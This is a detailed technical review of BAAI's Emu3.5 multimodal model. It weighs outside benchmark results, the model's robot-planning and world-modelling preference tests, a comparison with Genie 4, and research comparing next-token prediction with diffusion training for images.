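Luo and colleagues' editing results are good support for BAAI's claims. Emu3.5 was the best of the five open models they tested on editing, and it also led when several edits were made in sequence (4.89 against 4.45 for Bagel). Their comparison doesn't include Qwen-Image-Edit or any closed model, so it can't confirm BAAI's narrow wins over those.

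The outside GenEval score is four points lower than BAAI's. The two groups that worked on faster decoding report a similar baseline of 80.5 for Emu3.5-Image at 512 by 512 pixels. Prompt rewriting or image size might explain the difference.

The DPG-Bench result is harder to believe, since it puts Emu3.5 well below Emu3 (80.3). Two other models in this evaluation, BLIP3-o and Ovis-U1, also score more than 80 on GenEval but just over 60 on DPG-Bench. That points to a problem with the settings more than with Emu3.5's ability to follow long prompts. Luo and colleagues warn that other ways of prompting or decoding could change their results.

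The Emu3.5 paper also reports results on WISE, which tests whether a model can apply knowledge that the prompt only implies, for example about a festival or a chemical reaction. Emu3 scored 0.337 and Emu3.5 scored 0.633. The paper's text describes Emu3.5 as the leader, but its table lists MMaDA, a diffusion-based model, slightly higher at 0.656. A large gain in knowledge over Emu3 would be expected, since Emu3.5 started from Qwen3.

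*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests answers that combine text and pictures, such as an explanation of how to draw a cartoon cat with a picture for each step. It has 1,000 questions and 10,417 specific criteria, which people checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides which criteria each answer meets.

| Model | Average | Everyday skills | Explaining research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 66.4 | 63.8 | 51.9 |
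| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 63.0 | 71.6 |
| Emu3.5 | 49.1 | 62.0 | 31.6 |
| Bagel | 31.0 | 33.6 | 20.0 |

Emu3.5 was easily the best of the five open models but well behind the closed ones. It nearly matched Gemini on everyday skills, which resemble the illustrated guides in Emu3.5's fine-tuning data, and did worst on questions that require technical knowledge. The test uses specific criteria, which makes it stricter than asking a judge for an overall impression. Emu3.5 did worse here than in BAAI's own preference tests, where its illustrated guides beat Gemini's more often than they lost.

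### Image understanding

Unlike the Emu3 paper, the Emu3.5 report includes no standard benchmarks for image understanding or video generation, and it has none for language either. The omission is surprising because BAAI fine-tuned the model partly on questions about images.

Luo and colleagues ran the understanding tests, with poor results:

| Benchmark | Emu3 | Emu3.5 | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
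| MMBench, English (general visual skills) | 59.5 | 17.6 | 82.7 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 31.4 | 29.2 | 51.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with diagrams) | 44.9 | 30.6 | 71.6 |
| MMStar (questions that require the image) | 43.6 | 30.3 | 63.2 |
| MME, perception | 1,176 | 832 | 1,692 |
| MME, cognition | 213 | 271 | 695 |

Designing a model for generation may harm its visual understanding, but Emu3.5's score of 17.6 on MMBench is low enough to suggest that the scoring program failed to find many of its answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks need a program to find the chosen letter in the model's reply, and it can fail when the reply is long. In *Learning to Look* (2026), a different model scored 0.089 on MMMU because the program couldn't find most of its answers. The same replies scored 0.551 with better rules for finding the answers.

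Another of Luo and colleagues' tests, Unified-Bench, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The model describes a picture and then draws a new one from its own description, and software compares the two pictures, so there is no letter to find. Emu3.5 scored 0.51, against 0.83 for both Bagel and Janus-Pro. Since Emu3.5 draws well from text, the descriptions were probably the weak part. However, an unsuitable prompt format could have lowered its scores on both kinds of test, and its success at editing shows that it can at least find the right object in a picture and change it.

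Emu3.5 may understand images less well than Emu3 does. Unlike Emu3, it has no separate version tuned for questions about images, and most of its fine-tuning data has pictures as the output. The published evidence therefore favours a real decline, though probably a smaller one than the MMBench scores suggest.

### Models released since

BAAI's comparisons reflect the models available in late 2025. OpenAI has followed GPT-Image-1 with versions 1.5, 2 and 2.5, all of which *GenOlympiad* (2026) cites. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests newer Chinese models, including Qwen-Image-2.1 and Seedream 5.0.

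Other models have since matched or beaten Emu3.5 on the benchmarks BAAI used. By April 2026, the model in *Context Unrolling in Omni Models* had scored 7.75 on GEdit-Bench, compared with 7.59 for Emu3.5. It matched Emu3.5 on long English text (0.975) and beat it on long Chinese text (0.968 against 0.928). *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) also reports a new best editing result among open models.

Researchers have moved to harder tests, which often leave out Emu3.5. *GEditBench v2* (2026) compares 16 editing models, not including Emu3.5. Closed models lead, and the best open one is FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as Emu3.5 and needs only four diffusion steps. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (October 2026) still ranked a closed model, GPT-Image-2, ahead of open editors such as JoyAI-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit. On GenEval 2, people judged that the best of eight models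 from 2025 or earlier, a group that didn't include Emu3.5, got every detail right in only 35.8% of its pictures.

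## Tests of world modelling and robot planning

BAAI's main new claim for Emu3.5 is that it can predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions. Image benchmarks don't test this. BAAI's evidence comes from four tests in which ChatGPT compared Emu3.5's sequences of pictures and text with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Emu3.5 won all four, two of them by a wide margin. The tests are reasonable evidence that it produces more coherent illustrated sequences than Gemini for exploration and robot tasks, but they don't show that its predictions are correct. Better evidence that next-token prediction can help a robot comes from controllers based on the older Emu3.

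### BAAI's preference tests

Both models responded to the same prompts, for example with an illustrated story or a series of steps for a robot. ChatGPT then chose the better response, using a list of criteria for each task. *Emu3.5* gives these results:

| Task | Emu3.5 wins | Ties | Gemini wins | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual narrative | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% | Quality of the pictures, the text and the match between them |
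| Visual guidance | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% | Relevant and complete steps, clear instructions, match of text and image, coherent procedure, informative pictures, task completion, image quality |
| World exploration | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% | Plausible path, spatial consistency, global coherence, rich environment, match of text and image, image quality, text quality, task completion |
| Embodied manipulation | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% | Clear subtasks, match of text and image, progress on the task, image quality, constant background, consistency with physical laws |

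BAAI gives the number of samples only for the robot test, so the reliability of the other three results is uncertain. If $w$ is the share of wins, $l$ the share of losses and $n$ the number of samples, the standard error of the gap between wins and losses is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

If each test had 200 samples, which is a guess, the standard error of a gap would be about 6.7 percentage points. The 8.7-point gap on visual narrative could easily be due to chance, and the 12.5-point gap on visual guidance would be borderline. The gaps of 31 points on exploration and 37 on manipulation are probably too large to be due to chance.

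The report's introduction claims "clear superiority" for Emu3.5 over Gemini on the new capabilities, but its results section calls the two models comparable on visual narrative. The second description fits the numbers better, and it also fits the near tie between Emu3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on everyday skills in UEval.

BAAI published overall preferences but no scores for the separate criteria. This matters most for the robot test, where only one of the six criteria is about physics. Emu3.5 could have won by describing the subtasks more clearly and keeping the background constant, while making as many physical errors as Gemini.

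The report doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, compare its choices with people's, or mention whether the team swapped the order of the two responses. Language models used as judges often favour whichever response comes first, or the longer one. The exploration test had no ties, which suggests that ChatGPT had to pick a winner even when the two responses were about equally good. As with the image benchmarks, Emu3.5's reinforcement learning may have given it an advantage with this type of judge.

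The choice of comparison model probably matters more. BAAI had fine-tuned Emu3.5 on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is a general image generator and editor. Emu3.5's margin was largest on exploration and manipulation, the tasks Google had the least reason to train Gemini for. Much of the advantage may therefore come from training on the task format. A comparison with another model fine-tuned on the same robot recordings would be a better test of whether Emu3.5's pre-training on long videos helped.

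### The robot test set

The robot test covers five types of robot and more than 50 tasks, each with 3 to 13 steps. BAAI took 109 samples from a validation set it had kept out of training. It made another 192 by having Gemini alter starting images, for example by moving the robot arm or changing the lighting, objects, camera angle or background. It also photographed 10 indoor scenes.

These parts add up to 311, but BAAI gives the total as 331. The published percentages suggest that the total is right. If ChatGPT judged each sample once, 222 wins, 8 ties and 101 losses out of 331 round to the published 67.1%, 2.4% and 30.5%. No number of wins out of 311 rounds to 67.1%, since 208 would be 66.9% and 209 would be 67.2%. One of the three parts is therefore probably 20 too low, but this doesn't affect the conclusions.

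The altered images are a sensible test of whether Emu3.5 can handle unfamiliar scenes. BAAI says Emu3.5 beat Gemini on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, but publishes only the combined figure. It also publishes only a combined figure for the exploration test, which mixed scenes from BAAI's own data with new ones.

A more serious limitation is that no robot acted in the altered scenes, so there is no real outcome to compare with Emu3.5's predictions. BAAI had recordings of what the robot did next for the 109 unaltered samples, but it doesn't report how closely the predicted keyframes matched the recorded ones.

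The report's best example of generalisation is folding a T-shirt. In the training recordings, the collar faced the near side of the table. BAAI tested Emu3.5 on pictures with the collar facing the far side, a different camera angle and a new background. The model still identified the sleeves, collar and corners, and it generated pictures of the shirt being folded in the planned order. This suggests that it had learned something about shirts and not just where to put cloth in the picture. However, BAAI chose the example and gives no success rate for shirts in unfamiliar positions.

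BAAI also notes that some starting pictures showed no robot arm, and that Emu3.5 added one in a reasonable position. This is more useful for illustration than for planning, because a real arm is already in a particular place, and a plan that starts with an imagined arm may require a movement the real one can't make.

### Plausible pictures and correct predictions

Suppose the instruction is "pour the water into the glass" and Emu3.5 produces a picture of a full glass in the same kitchen, next to the same jug. ChatGPT, as the judge, could reasonably prefer this to a picture in which the jug has changed shape. But if the jug held only enough water for half a glass, the prediction is wrong, and ChatGPT may not be able to tell from the pictures.

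Researchers could test prediction by comparing the model's pictures with recordings of the same action. They could also keep the starting image fixed, change the action, and check whether the predicted result changes correctly. The most direct test of planning is to have a robot carry out the planned steps and count how often it succeeds.

The preference tests do none of this, so BAAI's statement that the model maintains "strict compliance with physical laws" goes well beyond its evidence. The report's conclusion more cautiously describes the new abilities, "such as visual narratives and visual guidance", as "still under-evaluated" and calls for systematic benchmarks with human evaluation. It also lists agents that act in the physical world as future work.

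### Robot controllers based on Emu3

Controlling a robot is a harder test than only drawing a plan. The controller receives a camera image, outputs a movement, and then receives a new image showing what the movement did. In this closed loop, a mistake changes the situation the controller has to handle next.

According to Huang Tiejun, the *Nature* article covers a version of Emu3 that controls a robot. *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controller called UniVLA that uses the same kinds of text and image tokens as Emu3. Three of the paper's eight authors also worked on Emu3.5, so it is not independent evidence about BAAI's approach. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

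UniVLA turns movements into tokens too, so that one network can predict text, images and actions. It uses an existing method called FAST, which takes a short run of $H$ positions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ and describes it as a mixture of slow and fast waves:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} a_n \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{H}\left(n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

For a joint that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 6, −3.15, 0 and −0.22. Rounding these to whole numbers leaves only two nonzero values. Smooth movements therefore need few tokens, though rounding loses a little precision.

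The team trained UniVLA in two stages, starting from a pretrained vision-language model:

| Stage | Sequence | Tokens that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Instruction, image, image, image, … | Images only |
| Robot control | Instruction, image, action, image, action, … | Actions only |

The world-model stage needs only videos and instructions, so it can use recordings without motor commands. Wang, Li and colleagues report that this stage made the later training more efficient and improved the controller, especially on long or unfamiliar tasks. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, UniVLA succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for π0-FAST, an earlier controller with the same kind of action tokens.

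CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, tests longer sequences of tasks. It has 34 tasks, such as lifting or pushing an object, in four versions of a tabletop environment (A, B, C and D). The controller gets five instructions in a row, and its score is the average number of tasks it completes before failing. *Chain of World* (2026) gives results for UniVLA and for a newer controller trained from the pretrained Emu3 model. The researchers retrained UniVLA themselves, used the same robot datasets for both controllers, and ran 1,000 sequences per test. The columns headed 1 to 5 show the share of sequences in which the controller completed at least that many tasks.

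| Training environments (test in D) | Controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | UniVLA | 98.8% | 93.4% | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.4% | 4.40 |
| A, B, C and D | Chain of World | 97.2% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 4.47 |
| A, B and C | UniVLA | 97.2% | 90.2% | 82.6% | 74.1% | 66.1% | 4.10 |
| A, B and C | Chain of World | 96.8% | 91.2% | 84.4% | 77.9% | 70.8% | 4.21 |

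The results are strong, especially in the last two rows, where the controllers were not trained in the test environment. TLA and Dita, two controllers with other designs, averaged 3.80 and 3.61 in that setting.

The table also shows that UniVLA became less reliable over a sequence of tasks in the unfamiliar environment. It completed the first task 97% of the time, but completed the fifth in only 89% of the sequences in which it had completed the first four (66.1 divided by 74.1). One likely reason is that each task starts with the objects where the controller left them, perhaps with a block in an awkward corner. Emu3.5's picture plans avoid this difficulty because each keyframe shows the previous step as the model imagined it.

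Emu3-based controllers do better on some tasks than others. On a simulated test modelled on Google's robots, the retrained UniVLA succeeded 44.9% of the time, behind SpatialVLA (57.6%) and villa-X (59.7%). UniVLA succeeded 87% of the time at picking up a can but only 19% at opening and closing drawers. The Chain of World controller reached 60.9% overall, slightly ahead of all three.

Evidence from real robots is more limited. Wang, Li and colleagues also applied UniVLA to a physical ALOHA robot. Chain of World describes a robot arm trained to grasp cups of four colours, using 127 demonstrations of about 20 seconds each. The paper reports that the arm still followed instructions correctly the next day under different lighting, but gives no success rate.

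These results suggest that learning to predict video gives a network something useful for control. They are weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate, because CALVIN scores the robot's actions and UniVLA's second stage counts only the loss on actions. In the first stage, UniVLA predicts images from a general instruction, not from specific movements. It could therefore learn what usually happens when someone pours water without learning what effect a particular wrist movement would have.

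The example predictions pictured in *Chain of World* are less encouraging. A version trained to predict five future frames sometimes left the scene almost unchanged when the task was to pour something or open a fridge. Another version, which predicted only the final frame, produced a fridge with a single door and, when asked to put a pudding in a basket, produced an image close to the starting one. The paper's own method, which first predicts a compressed description of the motion, did better on these examples.

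This comparison is relevant to Emu3.5, which also skips to the end of each subtask. Emu3.5 is about four times larger and had far more training, so it may well make fewer such errors. But the Chain of World examples, though few and selected by the researchers, show how a model can miss the change it is supposed to predict when nothing represents the motion in between.

The best time span for control also seems to be short. Chain of World varied the number of images and the length of each run of actions, and its controller did best on LIBERO with a span of about two seconds. Longer runs of actions made it worse, particularly on long tasks. Emu3.5's keyframes, one per subtask, are better suited to deciding what to do next than to guiding movement.

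Even in that role, Emu3.5 would be slow. At BAAI's fastest token-by-token speed, generating a 720-by-720-pixel keyframe takes about a minute, so a five-step plan takes about five minutes. That wait might be acceptable once, but a robot that dropped something would need a new plan and have to wait again. Parallel generation with DiDA should reduce the time to several seconds per keyframe.

### Comparison with Genie 4

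Speed matters even more when a person wants to explore a simulated place. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, introduced in October 2026, generates a scene continuously while the user moves through it. As Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported, only selected testers had access at first. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page now lists wider access and describes what the system can do:

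| | Emu3.5 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Separate views with text | Continuous video with sound |
| Control | One instruction for each new view, or none in free exploration | Keyboard, mouse and text prompts while the scene runs |
| Speed | 10 seconds per image at best | Real time |
| Length | Up to 16 views of 720 × 720 pixels | About a minute |
| Access | Public weights, without DiDA | Google subscription and developer services |

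Genie 3 produces 24 frames per second at 720p, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Google's page gives no frame rate for its successor, Genie 4, but at that rate Genie 4 would produce 240 frames in the 10 seconds that the fast version of Emu3.5 needs for one image of similar size.

Emu3.5 and Genie 4 may cover similar amounts of time. Emu3.5's pre-training videos have one keyframe every 3.7 seconds, so 16 views at that spacing would span about a minute, which is Genie 4's limit. But if a ball falls off a table, Emu3.5 can show it on the table and then on the floor, while Genie 4 has to generate the fall and the bounce, where any error is visible. Genie 4 also has to respond if the user turns away halfway through.

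For robots, Google has tried a division of labour that resembles Emu3.5's chain of instructions and keyframes. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes a plan with several steps, and Genie 4 receives each step as a caption while it generates the scene. Emu3.5 does both jobs in one network, with the advantage that each new instruction can depend on the pictures so far. Google can achieve something similar by having a model monitor the output. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash checks the frames to see whether each planned step has happened.

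Genie 4 is clearly ahead in speed and control, but Google hasn't shown that its physics is accurate either. Popular AI notes that the launch examples came without a reproducible physics benchmark, and that a believable watermelon explosion doesn't show that force and momentum stay consistent across many trials. Viewers of Google's videos noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a helmet appear on a motorcyclist. Google warns that objects and details can drift, especially in longer sessions.

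heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that Google's Genie researchers consider direct comparisons between world models hardly possible at present, because companies use the term for very different things. Some simple tests would still work for both Genie and Emu3.5. Popular AI suggests placing an object behind a wall, moving away, and checking on return whether the same object is still there. A researcher could run this test on Emu3.5 with the public weights and a few text instructions, then repeat it in many scenes and count the failures.

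## Experiments that compare next-token prediction with other designs

Experiments outside BAAI support training one network on text, images and video together, but they don't show that next-token prediction is the best way to train it on images. The most direct comparison, from 2024, favoured diffusion, and the main studies from 2026 each address only part of the question. Companies have built large working systems with several different image losses.

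### The case for one loss

The Chinese company Meituan has adopted an approach very close to Emu3.5's. Its report, *LongCat-Next* (2026), argues that if every medium becomes a sequence of discrete tokens, developers can reuse the software and training methods built for language models. Describing a picture and drawing one become the same task, and a narrated video or an illustrated web page can serve as training data without a separate loss for each medium.

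Discrete tokens also take up little storage space. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026), which describes the next-token model UniAR, reports about 30% higher pre-training throughput with discrete tokens than with continuous inputs. The gain comes from tokenizing the images once in advance and storing them compactly.

Even with a single loss, BAAI had to halve the weight of visual tokens to balance the media. The single loss also doesn't have to be next-token prediction. The model in *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) handles text, speech and images by masking a random share of the discrete tokens and learning to fill the gaps. Most of the arguments above apply equally well to that design. The advantage specific to next-token prediction is that it has been shown to work at larger scale. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion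 Language Model* (2026), nobody has yet scaled discrete diffusion to the parameters, data and compute of the leading autoregressive models.

### The case against discrete visual tokens

The first problem is that image tokenizers still lose a lot of detail, although they have clearly improved. *TokBench* (2025) measures what share of the text in an image is still readable by software after a tokenizer has encoded and decoded the image. At 256 by 256 pixels, the software could read 93.0% of the text when the images were only resized, 15.7% after the VAR tokenizer and 2.9% after Chameleon's. At 512 by 512 pixels, Chameleon's figure rose to 11.6%, and BAAI reports 41.5% for Emu3.5's tokenizer.

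Slow generation is easier to solve. Parallel generation methods already exist for Emu3.5, and a tokenizer can also reduce the number of tokens by using larger blocks. UniAR uses blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, so it needs 1,024 tokens for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, compared with 4,096 for Emu3.5.

Image patches also have no natural order. Emu3.5 generates them row by row, so it draws the sky before the building underneath. *Fluid* (2024) compared image generators with discrete and continuous tokens, in row-by-row and random order. The loss kept falling with more compute, but picture quality began to level off at 3 billion parameters for the version with discrete tokens and row-by-row order. Emu3.5 uses the same combination at about ten times the size. Its falling loss is therefore weak evidence that its pictures kept improving at the same rate, although better tokenizers may have moved the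 point where quality levels off.

Some newer tokenizers encode the whole image as a short one-dimensional sequence of tokens instead of a grid. *MoETok* (2026) used one to train a 4-billion-parameter next-token model that beat the other autoregressive models in its comparison on GenEval and DPG-Bench. But such compression can make text in images unreadable. TiTok, an earlier one-dimensional tokenizer, left only 0.09% of the text readable in the 256-pixel test.

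The dispute is hard to settle from theory. *Heptapod* (2025) argues that the choice between discrete and continuous tokens is "mathematically immaterial" for this kind of modelling. Next-token training directly raises the probability of real images, and diffusion's squared error corresponds to a lower bound on that probability. The remaining question is which method raises the probability more efficiently.

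*Transfusion* compared its two-loss design with Chameleon's discrete-token design under controlled conditions. The two-loss design reached the same image score with 1/34 of the compute. It also did better on text, even though both designs trained on text with next-token prediction. Predicting discrete image tokens may have taken up network capacity that could have been used for language.

This 34-fold gap is the best available evidence against Emu3's approach. I expect it to be smaller with current tokenizers, but discrete tokens would still have to improve a lot to catch up.

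### The study by Tong and colleagues

In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University varied one design choice at a time in networks that learn from text and images together. They trained the networks from scratch because starting from a pretrained language model, as Emu3.5 does, makes it hard to tell what the multimodal training contributed.

Their standard network has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion for any one token, since text and images have separate weights in part of each layer. The largest data comparisons used about a trillion tokens, half of them text and the rest from sources such as video, captioned images and robot navigation. Text has the usual next-token loss. Images have a flow-matching loss, a form of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image representation $z_0$:

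$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0, \qquad L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t) - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The total loss is the text loss plus three times the flow-matching loss.

The study compares six ways of representing an image, all continuous. Because it doesn't test discrete visual tokens, it can't show whether diffusion beats next-token prediction for images. It also leaves out interleaved images and text, which made up more than half of Emu3.5's pre-training data.

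#### Visual representation

Diffusion models usually work on the output of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Tong and colleagues found that SigLIP 2, a newer version of the network that BAAI used as a training target for its tokenizer, worked better both for answering questions about images and for generating them. The table shows the effect of adding their preferred choices one after another. Perplexity measures text prediction, and lower is better. DPG-Bench scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

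| Change, added to those above | Text perplexity | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline similar to Transfusion | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate weights for text and images | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 as the image encoder | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |
| Predicting the clean image instead of the direction | – | 0.65 |

A mixture of experts has many alternative blocks of weights in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. It has more parameters in total but needs no more computation per token.

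The encoder made the largest difference to the pictures, even though SigLIP 2 also discards detail. Between its first and last layers, image classification accuracy rises from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the pixel accuracy of reconstructions falls from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. Continuous representations therefore don't guarantee fine detail either. The encoder's large effect also qualifies the phrase "from scratch", because SigLIP 2 was trained on a huge collection of captioned images before the study began.

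#### World modelling

In the world-modelling test, the network predicted a moving robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement written as text. To plan a route, a search program sampled 120 sequences of movements at a time and looked for the one whose predicted final view was closest to a picture of the goal. Tong and colleagues then measured how far the planned route differed from the recorded one. This tests prediction much more directly than BAAI's preference tests do.

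Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved planning more than doubling the navigation data did. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, performance was competitive when navigation data made up just 1% of the mix, and a larger share helped very little.

These results support BAAI's decision to train on large amounts of general video, but they are not evidence for its choice of loss, because the experiments used a diffusion loss for images. The test also covers only moving a camera through a scene, as in Emu3.5's exploration data.

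#### How much data images need

Tong and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes with the same amount of compute to find the best size for each budget. They fitted power laws for the best number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ at compute $C$:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The last two columns apply the fitted exponents to a hundredfold increase in compute.

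| Network and medium | $a$ | $b$ | Increase in size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8.7× | 11× |
| Standard, images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5.5× | 18× |
| Mixture of experts, text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 6.6× | 15× |
| Mixture of experts, images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5.2× | 19× |

As a network grows, the ideal amount of image data rises faster than the ideal amount of text data. If a standard network grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the calculated ideal ratio of image data to text data rises 14-fold. With a mixture of experts, it rises about fivefold, so the compromise between the two media is less severe, though still no single amount of training is ideal for both.

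BAAI's training data, which is mostly visual tokens, fits this pattern. The exponents may not apply to Emu3.5, however, because they come from a diffusion loss and the study reports results for budgets up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while Emu3.5's pre-training used roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the same design to networks with 8 billion active parameters, trained with about 4 × 10²² operations, and finds that text and image losses still fall predictably.

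The scaling runs are also the best evidence for using one network. At 10²¹ operations, a standard network trained on both text and images had a text perplexity of 13.3, against 13.6 for one trained only on text. Its DPG-Bench score was 0.622, against 0.598 for one trained only to generate images. With a mixture of experts, the combined network was slightly worse on text (12.3 against 12.0). Combining text and images therefore reduced performance very little, if at all, at least with separate losses.

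### Scaling laws for models that only read images

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, fitted scaling laws for a different kind of model, which takes in images as continuous patches but is trained to predict only text tokens. These models can therefore read images but not generate them. Their "multimodal" loss measures how well they predict text that accompanies images.

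The networks use between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token. Each trained on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal ones. The best loss for a given amount of compute follows this formula:

$$L(C) = E + \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

$E$ is again the lower limit of the loss, and $C_c$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the loss approaches it. For ordinary text, the best model size grows as about $C^{0.65}$ and the best token count as $C^{0.35}$, and these exponents change little across the data mixes. For text that accompanies images, the exponent for model size falls from 0.686 to 0.622 as the number of multimodal tokens rises from 10 to 30 per 100 text tokens. When the mix has more images, the best split therefore puts slightly more of the compute into data.

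The study also estimates how much adding images reduces language ability. The second column shows how much compute increases when a developer adds multimodal tokens while keeping the model size and the amount of text fixed. The third shows how much extra compute is needed, according to the fitted law, to match the text loss of a text-only model.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Compute added | Extra compute needed to match text loss |
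|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The added compute is more than enough in each case if the developer can choose the best model size for it. The largest networks also averaged slightly higher on 16 text benchmarks with the most image data (46.0) than with none (44.8). Reading images seems to do little harm to language ability, which agrees with Tong and colleagues.

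The two studies differ sharply on how much model size should grow with compute. For text in a mixture-of-experts network, Tong and colleagues' exponents imply that a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a network 6.6 times as large and 15 times as much data, while Wu and colleagues' imply a network 20 times as large and 5 times as much data. The studies used different data and training schedules, and one fitted losses on held-out data while the other used training losses. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so it would be unwise to plan Emu3.5's successor from either set of exponents.

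*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) proposes a more detailed law for mixing data, with terms for repeated data and for how much each medium helps or hinders the others. The law may explain some of these differences, but it doesn't compare image losses.

### Experiments with discrete tokens

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the outside experiments closest to Emu3.5's recipe in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*. They added discrete visual tokens to Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and continued training with next-token prediction. Three of their tokenizers use IBQ, the method behind Emu3.5's tokenizer. The losses for text, images, text-to-image generation and image captioning all fell with more data and larger models, but at different rates. They conclude that a single average loss is too coarse to compare tokenizers.

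The study partly supports BAAI's tokenizer design. Training a tokenizer to capture an image's meaning, by matching images with captions, worsened its reconstructions (an rFID of 2.23 instead of 1.86) but made the tokens easier to model together with text. BAAI's SigLIP target has a similar purpose, so it was probably a good choice. A larger codebook could improve final results but didn't consistently make the tokens easier to model, and the study only tested codebooks of up to 16,384 entries, an eighth the size of Emu3.5's.

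All of these models used next-token prediction, so the study helps with choosing a tokenizer but doesn't show whether to use discrete tokens at all. That question is hard to settle by comparing losses. Image losses aren't directly comparable even between two discrete tokenizers, because their vocabularies differ, and comparing next-token loss with diffusion's squared error would make even less sense. Caption loss is a better common measure because the text vocabulary stays the same. In the study, it also predicted how well the models later generated images and answered questions about images.

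### ERNIE 5.0, Rho-1 and LongCat-Next

Several companies have built large systems that handle text and images in one network. Their descriptions sound alike, but the objectives differ.

| System | Starting point | Text | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | Qwen3 | Next token | Next discrete token; diffusion in the fast version |
| LongCat-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite | Next token | Next group of discrete tokens for one image position |
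| ERNIE 5.0 | Scratch | Next token, with some prediction further ahead | All discrete tokens of the next larger scale, then a diffusion refiner |
| Rho-1 | Scratch | Next token | Diffusion |

Baidu calls its objective next-group-of-tokens prediction. As the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains, the network first predicts a very coarse version of an image and then increasingly fine ones. If $R_k$ is the set of tokens at scale $k$, the probability of the image is:

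$$p(R_1, \dots, R_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(R_k \mid R_1, \dots, R_{k-1})$$

For example, an image with scales of 1, 4 and 16 tokens would take three steps, because the network predicts all the tokens of one scale in parallel. This removes most of the delay and avoids the arbitrary row-by-row order. Parallel prediction can introduce errors, so Baidu's team randomly changed some of the earlier tokens during training to teach the network to correct mistakes at later scales.

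To understand images, ERNIE 5.0 uses continuous features from before the step that rounds them to discrete tokens, because Baidu's team found that the compression loses fine detail. A diffusion model adds detail to the images ERNIE 5.0 generates. The team trained this model separately to avoid what they describe as conflicts between autoregressive and diffusion losses in one network. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that such conflicts needn't be serious, though their networks were far smaller.

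Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a 19-billion-parameter model that puts text, images, video and robot actions into one context. A text head predicts the next token, while a diffusion head turns noise into images and video, in eight passes in the version shown. This makes Rho-1 much closer to Transfusion than to Emu3.5, even though Reka calls all four kinds of data tokens.

Meituan's LongCat-Next is the best example of Emu3.5's approach from outside BAAI. It represents each image position with several tokens, each correcting the error left by the previous ones, which reduces the loss of detail. It uses about 3 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters per token. Meituan reports that it beats the similarly sized specialist Qwen3-VL-A3B on image understanding and competes with the image generator FLUX-dev. This suggests that discrete tokens don't inevitably lead to the poor image understanding that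 Emu3.5 showed in outside tests.

### What successful products can show

A working product shows that a design can succeed with enough data, compute and engineering, but not how well another design would have done with the same resources. The Decoder reports that ERNIE 5.0 has about 2.4 trillion parameters, more than 120 times as many as Rho-1, although ERNIE uses fewer than 3% of them at a time. If ERNIE produced better images, the reason could just as easily be its size, its data or its later tuning as its image loss. Its eighth place for text on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, is even weaker evidence about image generation.

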